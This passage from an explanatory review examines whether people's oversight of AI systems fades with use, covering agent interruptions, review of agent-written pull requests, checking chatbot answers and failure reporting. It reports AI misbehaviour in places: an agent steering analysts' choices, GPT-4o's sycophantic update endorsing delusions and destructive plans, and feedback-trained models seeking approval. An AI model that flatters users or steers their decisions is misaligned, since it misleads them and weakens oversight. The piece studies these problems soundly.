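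Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference in the planted-defect experiment, and professional expertise may not help much either. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with Claude Code on a statistical analysis. 86% of the time, they chose the option the agent had been randomly assigned to favour. These judgement calls had more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent was not necessarily a mistake, but the analysts had little reason to interrupt it even though it was steering them.

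Interruptions are probably also a poor replacement for prompts because they usually come after an action has begun, while a prompt comes before it. An agent can delete a folder before anyone reacts. A late interruption helps least when the action can't be undone, though such actions are rare. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions taken through its public API appear irreversible.

Anthropic's usage data cannot settle the dispute, because they count the interruptions that happened and not the failures that nobody interrupted. Several other measurements could:

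| Measurement | If experienced users monitor actively | If they catch only visible trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted silent failures that users stop under auto-approve | Rises with experience | Stays flat or falls |
| Reasons for interrupting, by experience | More corrections of work that looks fine on the surface | More responses to errors and delays |
| Time between a wrong action and the interruption | Short, often before any symptom | Long, usually after a symptom |
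| Interruptions per action, with auto-approve on | Holds steady or rises on tasks of equal difficulty | Falls, except when the agent visibly struggles |

The planted failures would provide the strongest evidence, provided that the same users encountered them both early and late in their use of the agent, at randomly chosen times. Logs alone would miss any failure that neither the user nor the company had noticed.

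## Human review of code written by agents

Reviewers see a pull request after the agent has finished, so they can read the whole change, run it, postpone the review or send the change back with comments. An approval prompt instead interrupts a task for a decision about one action that has not happened yet. Review is probably the better safeguard, but in the largest study of the subject, people who kept reviewing agents' pull requests came to approve more of them and comment on them less. In a laboratory, programmers who checked an agent's code missed most of the defects hidden in it. It is harder to show that experience made either group careless.

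### What the reviewer has to go on

The reviewer may not be the person who asked for the work. Suppose a colleague tells an agent to speed up a login page. The reviewer sees the changed lines and a description, which the agent may also have written, and has to work out what the colleague wanted before judging whether the code does it. The reviewer may question an assumption that the colleague never noticed making. But each may also assume that the other has looked closely at the code.

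A pull request also leaves out much of what the agent did. If the agent opened a file of passwords while working, the finished code may not show it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 52% said they carefully review most or all of the code. Even among these careful reviewers, 61% often approve prompts for at least one kind of agent action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers.

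### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. The requests went to public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, between January and July 2025. The study split each person's reviews into an early and a late half, and found that approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%.

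They also sorted the reviews by how much experience the reviewer had at the time and split them into ten groups. Approvals rose from 27.9% in the least experienced group to 42.4% in the most experienced, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Individually, 52% of reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so. The median reviewer had done only 17 reviews in all, so these changes came after fairly little exposure.

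The approval rate is the share of reviews that approved a change, so a rate of 30% does not mean that reviewers rejected 70% of the agents' work. Most reviews contained only comments, with no approval or request for changes, and a pull request can collect several such reviews before someone approves it. If every pull request were eventually approved, a rate of 30.1% would mean about 2.3 other reviews for each approval, and a rate of 36.8% would mean about 1.7. The rise could therefore reflect fewer rounds of discussion, with no change in how many pull requests were approved.

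Yu and colleagues tested several explanations other than habituation:

| Possible reason for the rise | What the researchers found | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers grew more lenient about all code | Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June | Agents may have taken over the easy changes and left people the hard ones |
| Something changed over those months, whatever the reviewer's experience | Experience predicted approval; the calendar date hardly did | A person's experience and the date always rise together, so 17 reviews can barely separate them |
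| Later pull requests were smaller | Median size stayed flat | Two changes of equal size can differ greatly in difficulty and quality |
| One agent got better | People who reviewed several agents became more approving of Copilot, Codex and Devin by similar amounts, about nine or ten points | All three may have improved together |

The comparison with human-written code is the most useful of these. In January reviewers approved agents' pull requests less often than people's, but by June they approved them about ten percentage points more often. A general increase in leniency cannot explain that reversal. However, the evidence that approvals of human-written code fell is weaker than the evidence that approvals of agents' code rose. Only 207 reviews of human-written pull requests date from July, and in a follow-up paper some of the same researchers describe the approval rate for human-written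 code over these months as having no clear direction.

### Did the agents' code improve?

The main gap in the study is that Yu and colleagues did not measure whether the agents' code got better. They acknowledge that all four main agents received updates during 2025. If the updates made the code more reliable, reviewers were right to approve more of it, and a reviewer whose approval rate stayed flat would have been getting worse at the job.

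Even a method that perfectly separated experience from calendar time could not rule out that the code under review had improved. Someone who has worked with an agent for months learns which tasks to give it and how to word the instructions, so the code they review may get better even if the agent never changes.

Yu and colleagues think the decline in reviewers' comments is better explained by habituation, because someone who had sensibly come to trust an agent would approve more but still inspect as deeply. Inline comments, which a reviewer attaches to a particular line, fell 22%, from 1.01 per review in the least experienced group to 0.79 in the most experienced. People whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

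That inference is weak, because comments show which problems a reviewer raised, not how many lines they read. A careful reviewer will also have less to comment on when the code is better. And the fall in comments may mostly result from the rise in approvals, rather than being separate evidence. If approvals never contained comments and other reviews averaged 1.4 at every level of experience, the overall average would drop from 1.01 to 0.81 just because the other reviews shrank from 72.1% of the total to 57.6%. Some approvals do come with comments, so this can't be the exact explanation, but it could account for most of the 22% fall.

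The follow-up also counts against a simple decline in effort. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) examined 10,104 inline comments by these reviewers. The average comment was 17.6 words long in the least experienced tenth and 17.5 in the most experienced. The comments reviewers did leave also stayed about as likely to name a specific piece of code or ask for a specific change.

The same researchers did find a change when they used a more sensitive method, which turns each comment into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Each reviewer's later comments differed from the earlier ones by more than chance would produce, but the reviewers changed in different directions. Moving to another part of a project could explain this as easily as boredom.

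The best test would track what happened to code after it was approved. If a larger share of the changes approved by experienced reviewers later had to be undone or repaired, their scrutiny would have fallen too far. If that share held steady or shrank while approvals rose, the reviewers would have been calibrating their trust. Neither paper could include this test because the dataset ends at the decision to accept the code.

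### Why pull requests waited longer

The median time between an agent opening a pull request and a person reviewing it rose from 3.9 hours in the early half of reviewers' histories to 13.5 hours in the late half. This time includes nights, meetings and other work, so the increase doesn't show that people were reading more slowly. If an agent opens a pull request at 8 p.m. and the reviewer approves it at 9 a.m. the next day, the recorded time is 13 hours even if the reading took two minutes.

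Yu and colleagues suggest that waits for review grew because reviewers had a backlog, because they had begun to leave routine agent work until last, or because agents had started submitting at different times of day. They favour the explanation that code waited longer and reviewers then spent less time reading it. The longer wait is plausible, but they had no record of reading time, so the claim that reviewers read for less time is a guess. Waiting time also had almost no relationship with whether the reviewer approved the code.

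A backlog would matter for oversight whatever caused it. Reviewers with 20 changes waiting have less time for each, so they may check less even if they have not become habituated.

### Defects that passed the tests

In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the researchers knew which code was faulty and how long people spent on it, information that the GitHub records lack. The 36 participants had asked for the code themselves, so they knew what it was meant to do, which a separate reviewer might not.

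Each participant completed two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent wrote one correct solution, one with a silent defect and one with a visible failure. The first two passed the automatic tests. The third failed, with a comment that pointed to the problem. The instructions had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. This figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Nine of 12 people fixed the billing code that ignored refunds, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable program that merged back-to-back classes into a single booking. The timetable program used "less than or equal to" in a comparison that needed "less than".

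Nearly everyone did some checking beyond the compulsory tests, so counting checks would have made their oversight look good. But in 23 attempts the extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own work. In 35 attempts participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they looked at the evidence and did not understand what it meant.

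If exposure to agents steadily wore down people's scrutiny, the second round should have gone worse than the first. It went much better:

| Share of silent-defect tasks in which participants... | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Made any check beyond the compulsory tests | 91.7% | 91.4% |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 50.0% | 62.9% |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 41.7% | 57.1% |
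| Recognised the defect | 30.6% | 54.3% |
| Fixed it | 27.8% | 51.4% |

People checked no more often in the second round, but they targeted their checks better and interpreted the results better. Between the rounds, the researchers had shown them how their first three solutions had performed. One participant, who had expected to pass all three tasks but failed one, suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly from then on. Practice with the tasks may have helped too, and the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the feedback.

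Open-source reviewers seldom get a results sheet like that. If they miss a defect, someone else may find it weeks later, and the reviewer may never hear about it. This could partly explain why scrutiny improved over one laboratory session and may have declined over seven months on GitHub, although the two studies measured such different things that their results may not conflict.

Experience with agents did not predict who found the silent defects. This is mildly reassuring, since heavy users should have done worse if use alone made people careless. But 36 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and experience may have opposing effects, teaching users where agents go wrong while giving them less reason to look.

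### Confidence as a guide to checking

In 79% of the cases where participants missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence in their code at four or five out of five. In the first round, their average confidence was 4.12 when they had missed the defect and 4.30 when they had fixed it. After they learned which of their solutions had failed, their average confidence on these tasks fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09.

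Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a full point more thorough on the one they fixed. However, they gave these ratings after finishing, and finding a bug would make most people feel thorough.

Participants' behavior was a better predictor of whether they found the defect. Those who found it took nearly twice as long as those who missed it and spent more of the task without typing (62% compared with 43%), presumably because they were reading or thinking. A monitoring system that measured attention by keystrokes and clicks would have marked some of the best reviewers as idle.

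*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch. In the experiment, 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are short statements of what a program's output must satisfy. The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and rejected 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about four out of five in both cases.

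Plain-language explanations of the assertions did not improve the programmers' judgement overall, and poor explanations raised their confidence from 3.99 to 4.25. That is worrying for pull requests, which often open with a fluent summary. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old. Newer models should make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't make people better at catching those that remain. Half of the assertions in the experiment were wrong, and if rarity has the same effect in code review as in visual search, reviewers who seldom see bad changes will miss a larger share of them.

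### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

Participants in the programming experiment fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure briefly renewed people's scrutiny and that a single success was enough to undo it.

The samples are far too small to support firm conclusions. Six people produced all 11 results in the second group, and two more fixes would have tripled their rate to 27%. The groups also faced a different mix of tasks, which matters because one bug was nine times as easy to catch as another. The difference remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but the main test, which allowed for each person contributing more than one result, only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.046).

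The size of the drop is also odd. Participants fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. If the failure had sharpened their attention for one task and the effect had then worn off, their success rate should have returned to about 39%. Instead it fell to 9%. Overconfidence after one good result might explain this, but so might chance variation among six people. Even the 39% is an imperfect baseline, since everyone in the second round had already seen a visible failure in the first.

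A failure could still plausibly make people more alert for a short time. Some drivers reported being more alert after their car did something unexpected, and in interviews before the experiment, one AI user recalled that a citation to a non-existent article "snapped me out of it". To find out how long the alertness lasts, researchers would have to test many more people, vary the number of correct tasks after a failure, and use the same defects in each position.

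### What experienced developers do

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, observed 13 experienced developers working with agents on tasks of their own choosing. Nine, all working in fields they knew well, carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three who were working outside their expertise did not necessarily read the code, but they watched the agent's decisions closely and tested what the program did.

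This is evidence against the idea that people who use agents regularly stop checking the code. But each developer spent 45 minutes explaining their work aloud to researchers on a video call, and few people would approve a change without reading it while being watched. The sessions took place between August and October 2025, and nobody followed up months later to see whether the same developers were still reading every line.

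Developers describe looser review habits in their ordinary work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers found agent-written code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct, although code can pass its tests and still contain silent defects like those in the laboratory. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers settle for efficient oversight because perfect oversight would take too long.

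The volume of code seems to be a large part of the problem. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce, and 51% had difficulty spotting problems in code that looked plausible. Half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. These reviewers know they don't fully understand what they are approving, so habituation describes their behavior poorly. But when a pull request contained a lot of AI-written code, 57% looked harder for needlessly large or complex changes, and only 7% reviewed it much like any other.

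Surveys also show that developers who distrust AI-generated code do not always check it. Sonar (2026), a company that sells code-checking tools, surveyed more than 1,100 developers and found that 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly. Only 48% said they always checked it before committing it (saving it to the project's history). So at least 48% of those surveyed neither fully trusted the code nor always checked it.

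Those findings conflict less than Sonar's description of a "critical" gap suggests. A developer can doubt AI code in general and still skip the check on a throwaway script. Full trust is also a very high bar, since few people would fully trust a colleague's code either. Sonar has an interest in making the gap look alarming, and the survey does not show how much of the unchecked code mattered.

The *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, was larger and let respondents express this kind of conditional trust. Of about 14,300 respondents, 48% said they trusted AI output when they could easily verify it, and 7% trusted it even for important work decisions. Stack Overflow reports that 87% now have some level of trust, up from 31% a year earlier. However, the answer options changed between the two surveys, and the 87% includes people who trust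 AI only for low-risk tasks, so the increase doesn't show that programmers became less wary.

People who use AI every day are also more likely to view it favourably (71%, compared with 62% of all respondents), according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). As with robotaxi riders, people who like the product are more likely to keep using it, so the gap does not show that using AI improved anyone's opinion of it.

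Trusting code only when it is easy to verify is sensible, but it works only if developers know when they have verified it. Most of the programmers who missed a silent defect had run extra checks and believed the code was fine, so they would have accurately reported in a survey that they check code.

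## Whether chatbot users keep checking answers

People often come to trust a chatbot more as they use it, but researchers do not know whether users also check its answers less. Studies that follow the same users over time mostly record what those users say about trust. The study that recorded checking most directly lasted about 20 minutes.

Checking an answer can mean opening a source, asking the chatbot a challenging question such as "how do you know?", or comparing the answer with one's own knowledge. A wrong answer usually shows no sign of being wrong, since an invented date looks just like a real one. Opening a source can reveal the error. A challenging question may only produce a more fluent version of the same mistake, and comparison works only for users who already know something about the subject.

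### A month of discussing the news

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people for four weeks. At weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a chatbot instructed to persuade them of the right answer, and afterwards judged new items alone.

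The researchers searched the conversations for phrases such as "that makes sense" and "are you sure". On this measure, agreement with the AI rose from 20.9% to 28.5% over the month (a chart caption gives the starting figure as 23.0%). Questioning rose from 12.8% to 17.7% by week 2, then fell to 15.6%. Only the rise was statistically significant. So participants questioned the AI about as much at the end as at the start, whereas habituation would be expected to reduce questioning.

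The extra agreement was also mostly justified. Before the study began, the researchers removed the six news items that the AI got wrong, so participants were talking to a system that was nearly always right. Anyone who noticed this and argued less was adjusting their trust to its accuracy. Participants had so few mistakes to catch that the study can't show whether they became worse at catching them.

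The results for unaided judgement are more worrying. When participants judged new items alone after using the AI, their accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower in week 4 than in week 0, or about 0.6 of an item out of four. Nearly all of the drop came from missing more fakes. People who are worse at spotting fakes are less able to check a chatbot's answer against their own judgement.

But accuracy at the start of each session, before any help from the AI, fell by only 6.8 points, which could be chance. That suggests tiredness or a short-lived dependence on the AI more than a lasting loss of skill. No control group did the same task without an AI, so boredom may also explain part of the decline.

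Rani and colleagues also sorted participants by how their comments changed, and counted 14 who had become more dependent on the AI and eight who had become more sceptical. These counts deserve little weight, because the paper uses one participant's remark about being "fairly passive" as an example of both groups.

### Trust over half an hour and over several weeks

Users' trust in a chatbot can rise within a single sitting. In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) had 302 people write an essay with a chatbot and rate their trust in it on a seven-point scale after each exchange. The ratings rose by an average of 0.111 points per exchange, or about half a point over a typical session of four or five exchanges. The median participant wrote for 23 minutes.

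Trust stayed roughly stable for 76.5% of participants and rose by two points or more for 15.6%. Those whose trust rose had started at 4.0 on average, compared with almost 6 for the stable group. This difference is partly due to the scale, which ends at 7, so someone who starts at 6 cannot rise two points.

These ratings measure trust, not whether participants checked the chatbot's answers. Participants also became less confident that they could write the essay alone, by 0.115 points per turn. That might make people less willing to overrule the chatbot, but Park and colleagues did not test this.

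Trust does not always keep rising with longer use. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), 49.3% of students reported more trust in a coding assistant after first using it, and 16.9% reported less. Decreases became more common after extended use, presumably because the students had run into some of the assistant's faults.

Other studies lasted long enough to detect a change in checking but measured other things. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) surveyed the same employees of a US state transport department before and after they used Microsoft's Copilot for eight weeks. All 16 questions were about usefulness, ease of use, intention to use Copilot, and trust.

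In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed people at a German university campus three times over six months. They report that people became less confident that they could prove an answer correct on harder problems. But the three rounds had 21, 36 and 23 participants, who were not all the same people, so the difference may reflect who answered. The surveys also measured people's confidence that they could check answers, not whether they did.

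### Whether ordinary users change at all

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied how people use a chatbot when nobody has set them a task. They analysed 812,650 conversations that 11,905 people had with Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024, and compared the first quarter of each person's active days with the last.

Individual users changed little over time. Their messages became 6–10% more complex, they completed 0–2% more of their tasks, and they used the chatbot for a somewhat narrower range of purposes. Changes across the whole user population were about three times as large, mostly because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users. Heavy users already differed from light users in their first conversations.

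This is better evidence about slow change than the month-long misinformation study, because it covers far more people who were pursuing their own purposes. It makes a gradual drift in habits over several months look less likely. But Hicke and Tomlinson did not measure checking, so it may still have declined. Someone could keep asking the same kinds of question but stop opening sources.

Their method could also miss a fast change. For someone active on 40 days, the first quarter covers ten days, so a habit formed in the first few conversations would look as if it had always been there. Hicke and Tomlinson cite research on other chat logs in which people settled into a way of wording requests within three to five conversations. If checking settles that quickly, people could lose much of their wariness in the first week and then behave consistently for months. That would also fit the rise in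 trust within one writing session.

Newcomers could mislead a deployer that tracks only averages. If 1,000 users consistently open a source for 20% of answers, and 1,000 newcomers who do so for 10% join them, the average drops to 15% even though nobody has become less careful.

### What a survey at one moment can show

Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh. Those who used ChatGPT more than once a week rated their trust in it at 3.43 out of 5, compared with 2.85 among less frequent users. Students who said they understood how such models work trusted it less than the others (3.06 compared with 3.35), though the difference was only just statistically significant.

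A survey taken at a single point in time cannot show habituation, because it compares different people. As with robotaxi riders, people who trusted the product from the beginning may use it more for that reason.

Even if frequent use does raise trust, it may do so because users have had good experiences. One computer science student told Bouyzourn and Birch that he trusted ChatGPT more than he had at the start because he had checked its answers and found them "accurate or close enough".

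Trust ratings may also be a poor predictor of how much people check. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 people, most of whom used chatbots daily. About two-thirds said they double-checked information before acting on it, but reported checking had almost no correlation with trust in the chatbot (r = 0.01). When Pyae excluded five people who gave the same answer to every question, the correlation became −0.12, with a plausible range from −0.28 to 0.04. It is therefore still possible that people who trust the chatbot more tend to check modestly less.

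Pyae measured trust and checking with one question each, and people can misjudge their own checking, as the programmers in the planted-defect experiment did.

### Records of people opening sources

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) directly recorded whether people checked a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 participants six factual questions and a chatbot whose initial answers were wrong half the time. Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension logged the pages they opened.

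Of the 199 people, 82 opened at least one page from a non-AI source for every question, 54 did so for only some questions, and 63 never did. Whether the chatbot's answer was right had no detectable effect on whether people looked elsewhere. Checking seems to depend heavily on the person, which fits the stable habits in the Copilot logs.

People were no less likely to open outside pages for later questions than for earlier ones. They sent the chatbot fewer messages as the session went on, which Yazan and colleagues attribute to fatigue. But six questions are too few to show what happens over weeks. The participants also knew about the extension, earned a small bonus for accuracy and had a web-search button in front of them, so they probably checked more than they would at home.

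Yazan and colleagues, unlike Pyae, found that people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult outside sources. However, they measured trust after the task, so checking may also have reduced trust if people looked things up, discovered wrong answers and then lowered their ratings.

People who visited more non-AI pages did not give more accurate answers, probably in part because the researchers had chosen questions on which web sources were confusing.

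The chatbot had linked to only 1% of the non-AI pages they opened. Nearly everyone who checked ran their own search or went elsewhere. A chatbot company that counted only clicks on its chatbot's links would have missed almost all of this checking.

People report clicking much more often in surveys than browsing records show. Pew Research Center analysed the March 2025 browsing records of 900 US adults, and Pixel Envy's *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic* quotes the low click rates it found for the AI summaries above Google's search results. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) asked people about AI search answers, and GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, quotes a 2026 news survey that asked about chatbots. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, describes a UK study for a publishers' trade body,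 which has an interest in showing that AI takes readers away from its members.

| Reported by | Whose behaviour | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Envy, quoting Pew | US Google users, 2025 | Visits to pages with an AI summary in which the user clicked a link in the summary | 1% |
| Reuters Institute | People who had seen AI search answers, 2025 | Say they always or often click links in them | 33% |
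| GIJN | People who use chatbots for news, 2026 | Say they always or often click through to original sources | 42% |
| Reeves | UK ChatGPT users, 2026 | Say they click through to links | About 25% |

The 1% is a share of visits and the other figures are shares of people, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap. If a third of users clicked a link on half of their visits, and all users searched equally often, about 17% of visits would include a click. People probably overstate how often they click, though the samples also differ. The rise from 33% to 42% does not show that people became more careful between 2025 and 2026, because the questions covered different products.

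Users also click through for reasons other than checking an answer. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports that 44% of chatbot users who click through do so to verify facts. Others may want to read more.

No published study appears to have recorded how often the same people open sources or check facts over their first weeks with a chatbot. This is the weakest part of the chatbot evidence. Researchers could fill the gap by asking new users to run an extension like Yazan and colleagues' for two months, starting with their first conversation. They would also need to grade a sample of the answers, since people might check less because the chatbot had improved or because they had switched to easier questions.

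### What makes people check again

Finding an invented reference can change how someone uses a chatbot. Bouyzourn and Birch interviewed a postgraduate who had begun to trust ChatGPT for gathering information. He then looked up its references, found that they did not exist, and stopped trusting it for complex work, though he still used it for grammar. Participants in Pyae's survey also named invented references and mathematical errors as reasons for doubt.

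Many people react less strongly. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about plausible but false answers from chatbots. When asked how these answers had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a slight drop and 31% a large one. Some of those who reported no change may have been wary already.

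In the same survey, 38% said they always verified what a chatbot told them, 51% did so selectively and 11% never did. A few people claimed to verify everything but then admitted that they relied on the chatbot's summaries. Some participants lost trust only when the survey showed them an example of a false answer. Ryser and colleagues questioned everyone only once, so they couldn't tell whether these participants later went back to their old habits.

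Lower trust may not lead to more careful behaviour, even in the short run. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that set out the evidence for each claim in a chatbot's answers about research papers. The 26 participants trusted the chatbot less with this interface, but they did not rely on its answers significantly less. Time pressure may have stopped some of them from acting on their doubts, and a modest change could easily go undetected in a group that small.

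Nobody knows how long renewed scrutiny lasts. There was a hint in the programming experiment that alertness after a visible failure might fade after one correct result, but the evidence came from six people. The postgraduate's caution seems to have lasted longer, perhaps because he had learned of specific tasks that ChatGPT did badly. A person can remember that references need checking long after the shock has worn off, but nobody has followed such users to see whether they keep checking.

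## Whether users keep reporting failures

Nobody knows whether people report fewer AI failures as they get used to a product, because no published study appears to have followed unprompted reports from the same users over time. Companies depend on these reports, and in several recent incidents users complained about faults that a company's own tests had missed. But people rate or report only a tiny share of what they see, and a company can't tell from the number of reports alone whether its product is improving or its users are paying less attention.

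### What a falling count can mean

The number of failure reports that a company receives depends on four things:

reports = uses × failure rate × chance of noticing × chance of reporting

The chance of noticing applies only to failures that happened, and the chance of reporting only to failures that someone noticed. Suppose people use a chatbot a million times a month and 1% of its answers contain a serious error. If users notice a fifth of the errors and report one in 20 of those, the company gets 100 reports. That number could halve in at least three ways:

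| | At first | The system improves | Users stop looking | Users stop bothering to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Failure rate | 1% | 0.5% | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of noticing | 20% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Chance of reporting | 5% | 5% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Reports | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Errors nobody noticed | 8,000 | 4,000 | 9,000 | 8,000 |

The company sees 50 reports in all three cases. A steady count can also be misleading. If use doubles while the chance that a user notices an error halves, the company still gets 100 reports, but unnoticed errors rise from 8,000 to 18,000.

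Ben Henderson, the Waymo customer who found less and less to report, could fit in any of the last three columns. An independent record of failures, like the one from the bus cameras in Austin, would at least show whether the system had improved.

The formula also leaves out false alarms. People complain about correct answers they dislike and about one-off mistakes that any chatbot makes, so reports of a real fault have to stand out from these other complaints.

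### The flattering ChatGPT update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and every user had it by the next day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the chatbot had begun to praise almost any idea, and even to support delusions and destructive plans. (AI researchers call this kind of flattery and agreement sycophancy.)

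According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company spent two days watching early usage and user feedback, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. That night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so users noticed the change without being told to look for it.

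User ratings, however, had been misleading. The update was the first to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT as an extra training signal, and OpenAI believes this helped weaken the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, the company also gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the numbers looked good, a decision it later called wrong.

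A thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer. A user told that a bad business plan is brilliant may well like the answer, and will see no failure to report. OpenAI said in its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The same problem appears in other companies' data. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for those that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare, but in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a larger share of thumbs-ups than usual. Users may not recognise the harm at the time, or some may want a chatbot to decide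 for them.

To test the effects of training a model to earn more approval, Meta trained versions of its chatbot partly on a prediction of which messages users would mark with a heart (Han, Chen and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025). The most heavily trained version received 28% more hearts from real users, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell. With too much of this training, a model could learn to end its messages with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The prediction also sometimes penalized appropriate refusals, because users rarely put a heart on a refusal.

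### Complaints about Claude in 2025 and 2026

In August and early September 2025, three separate faults made some of Claude's answers worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that by late August developers were widely sharing examples on Reddit, X and YouTube. They complained of worse code and broken or contradictory answers, and some suspected that Anthropic was secretly limiting the model to save money or computing power. Anthropic denied this but confirmed the drop in quality.

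The longest-running fault sent some requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the fault from 5 August to 4 September and records that it worsened on 29 August. It first affected about 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4, according to an unofficial condensed copy of the company's later account, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). A routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers then made the fault much more common, and negative reports rose sharply the same day. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

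Users reacted to the larger fault within a day, but the smaller one had already been present for more than three weeks. Background complaints may explain much of the delay. If users are unhappy with 5% of answers for ordinary reasons, and every misdirected request produces another bad answer, a fault that affects 0.8% of requests would raise complaints by about 15%. That increase could easily be mistaken for normal weekly variation. A fault that affects 16% of requests would quadruple complaints.

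Anthropic also found the reports hard to use because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, producing "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause". In a passage quoted in *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* (Willison, 2025), the company explains that its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. A report therefore gave engineers an example to examine, which they could not get from a general sense that users were unhappy.

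Something similar happened in spring 2026 with the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning the agent did before answering, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted its earlier reasoning in some sessions, and added an instruction to write less, which made the agent's code worse.

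At first, Anthropic could not easily distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its employees' own use of the product reproduced the problems. The reasoning bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Anthropic says it was ultimately able to find and fix the faults because people used its feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples online.

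| Fault | Began | Withdrawn or fixed | What went wrong for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | Rollback began 28 April | Flattery and uncritical agreement |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | Inconsistent, weaker answers |
| Claude Code reasons less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | Agent seemed less intelligent |
| Claude Code loses its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices |
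| Claude Code told to write less | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | Poorer code |

In all five cases, a product that people already knew had changed suddenly. Long experience may help users notice this kind of failure, because they remember how the product behaved before the change. They have no such comparison for a fault that has been there since the first day, and little for one that grows slowly. The list also includes only faults that somebody caught, and the companies' accounts don't give separate counts of reports from new and experienced users.

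### How rarely people rate an answer

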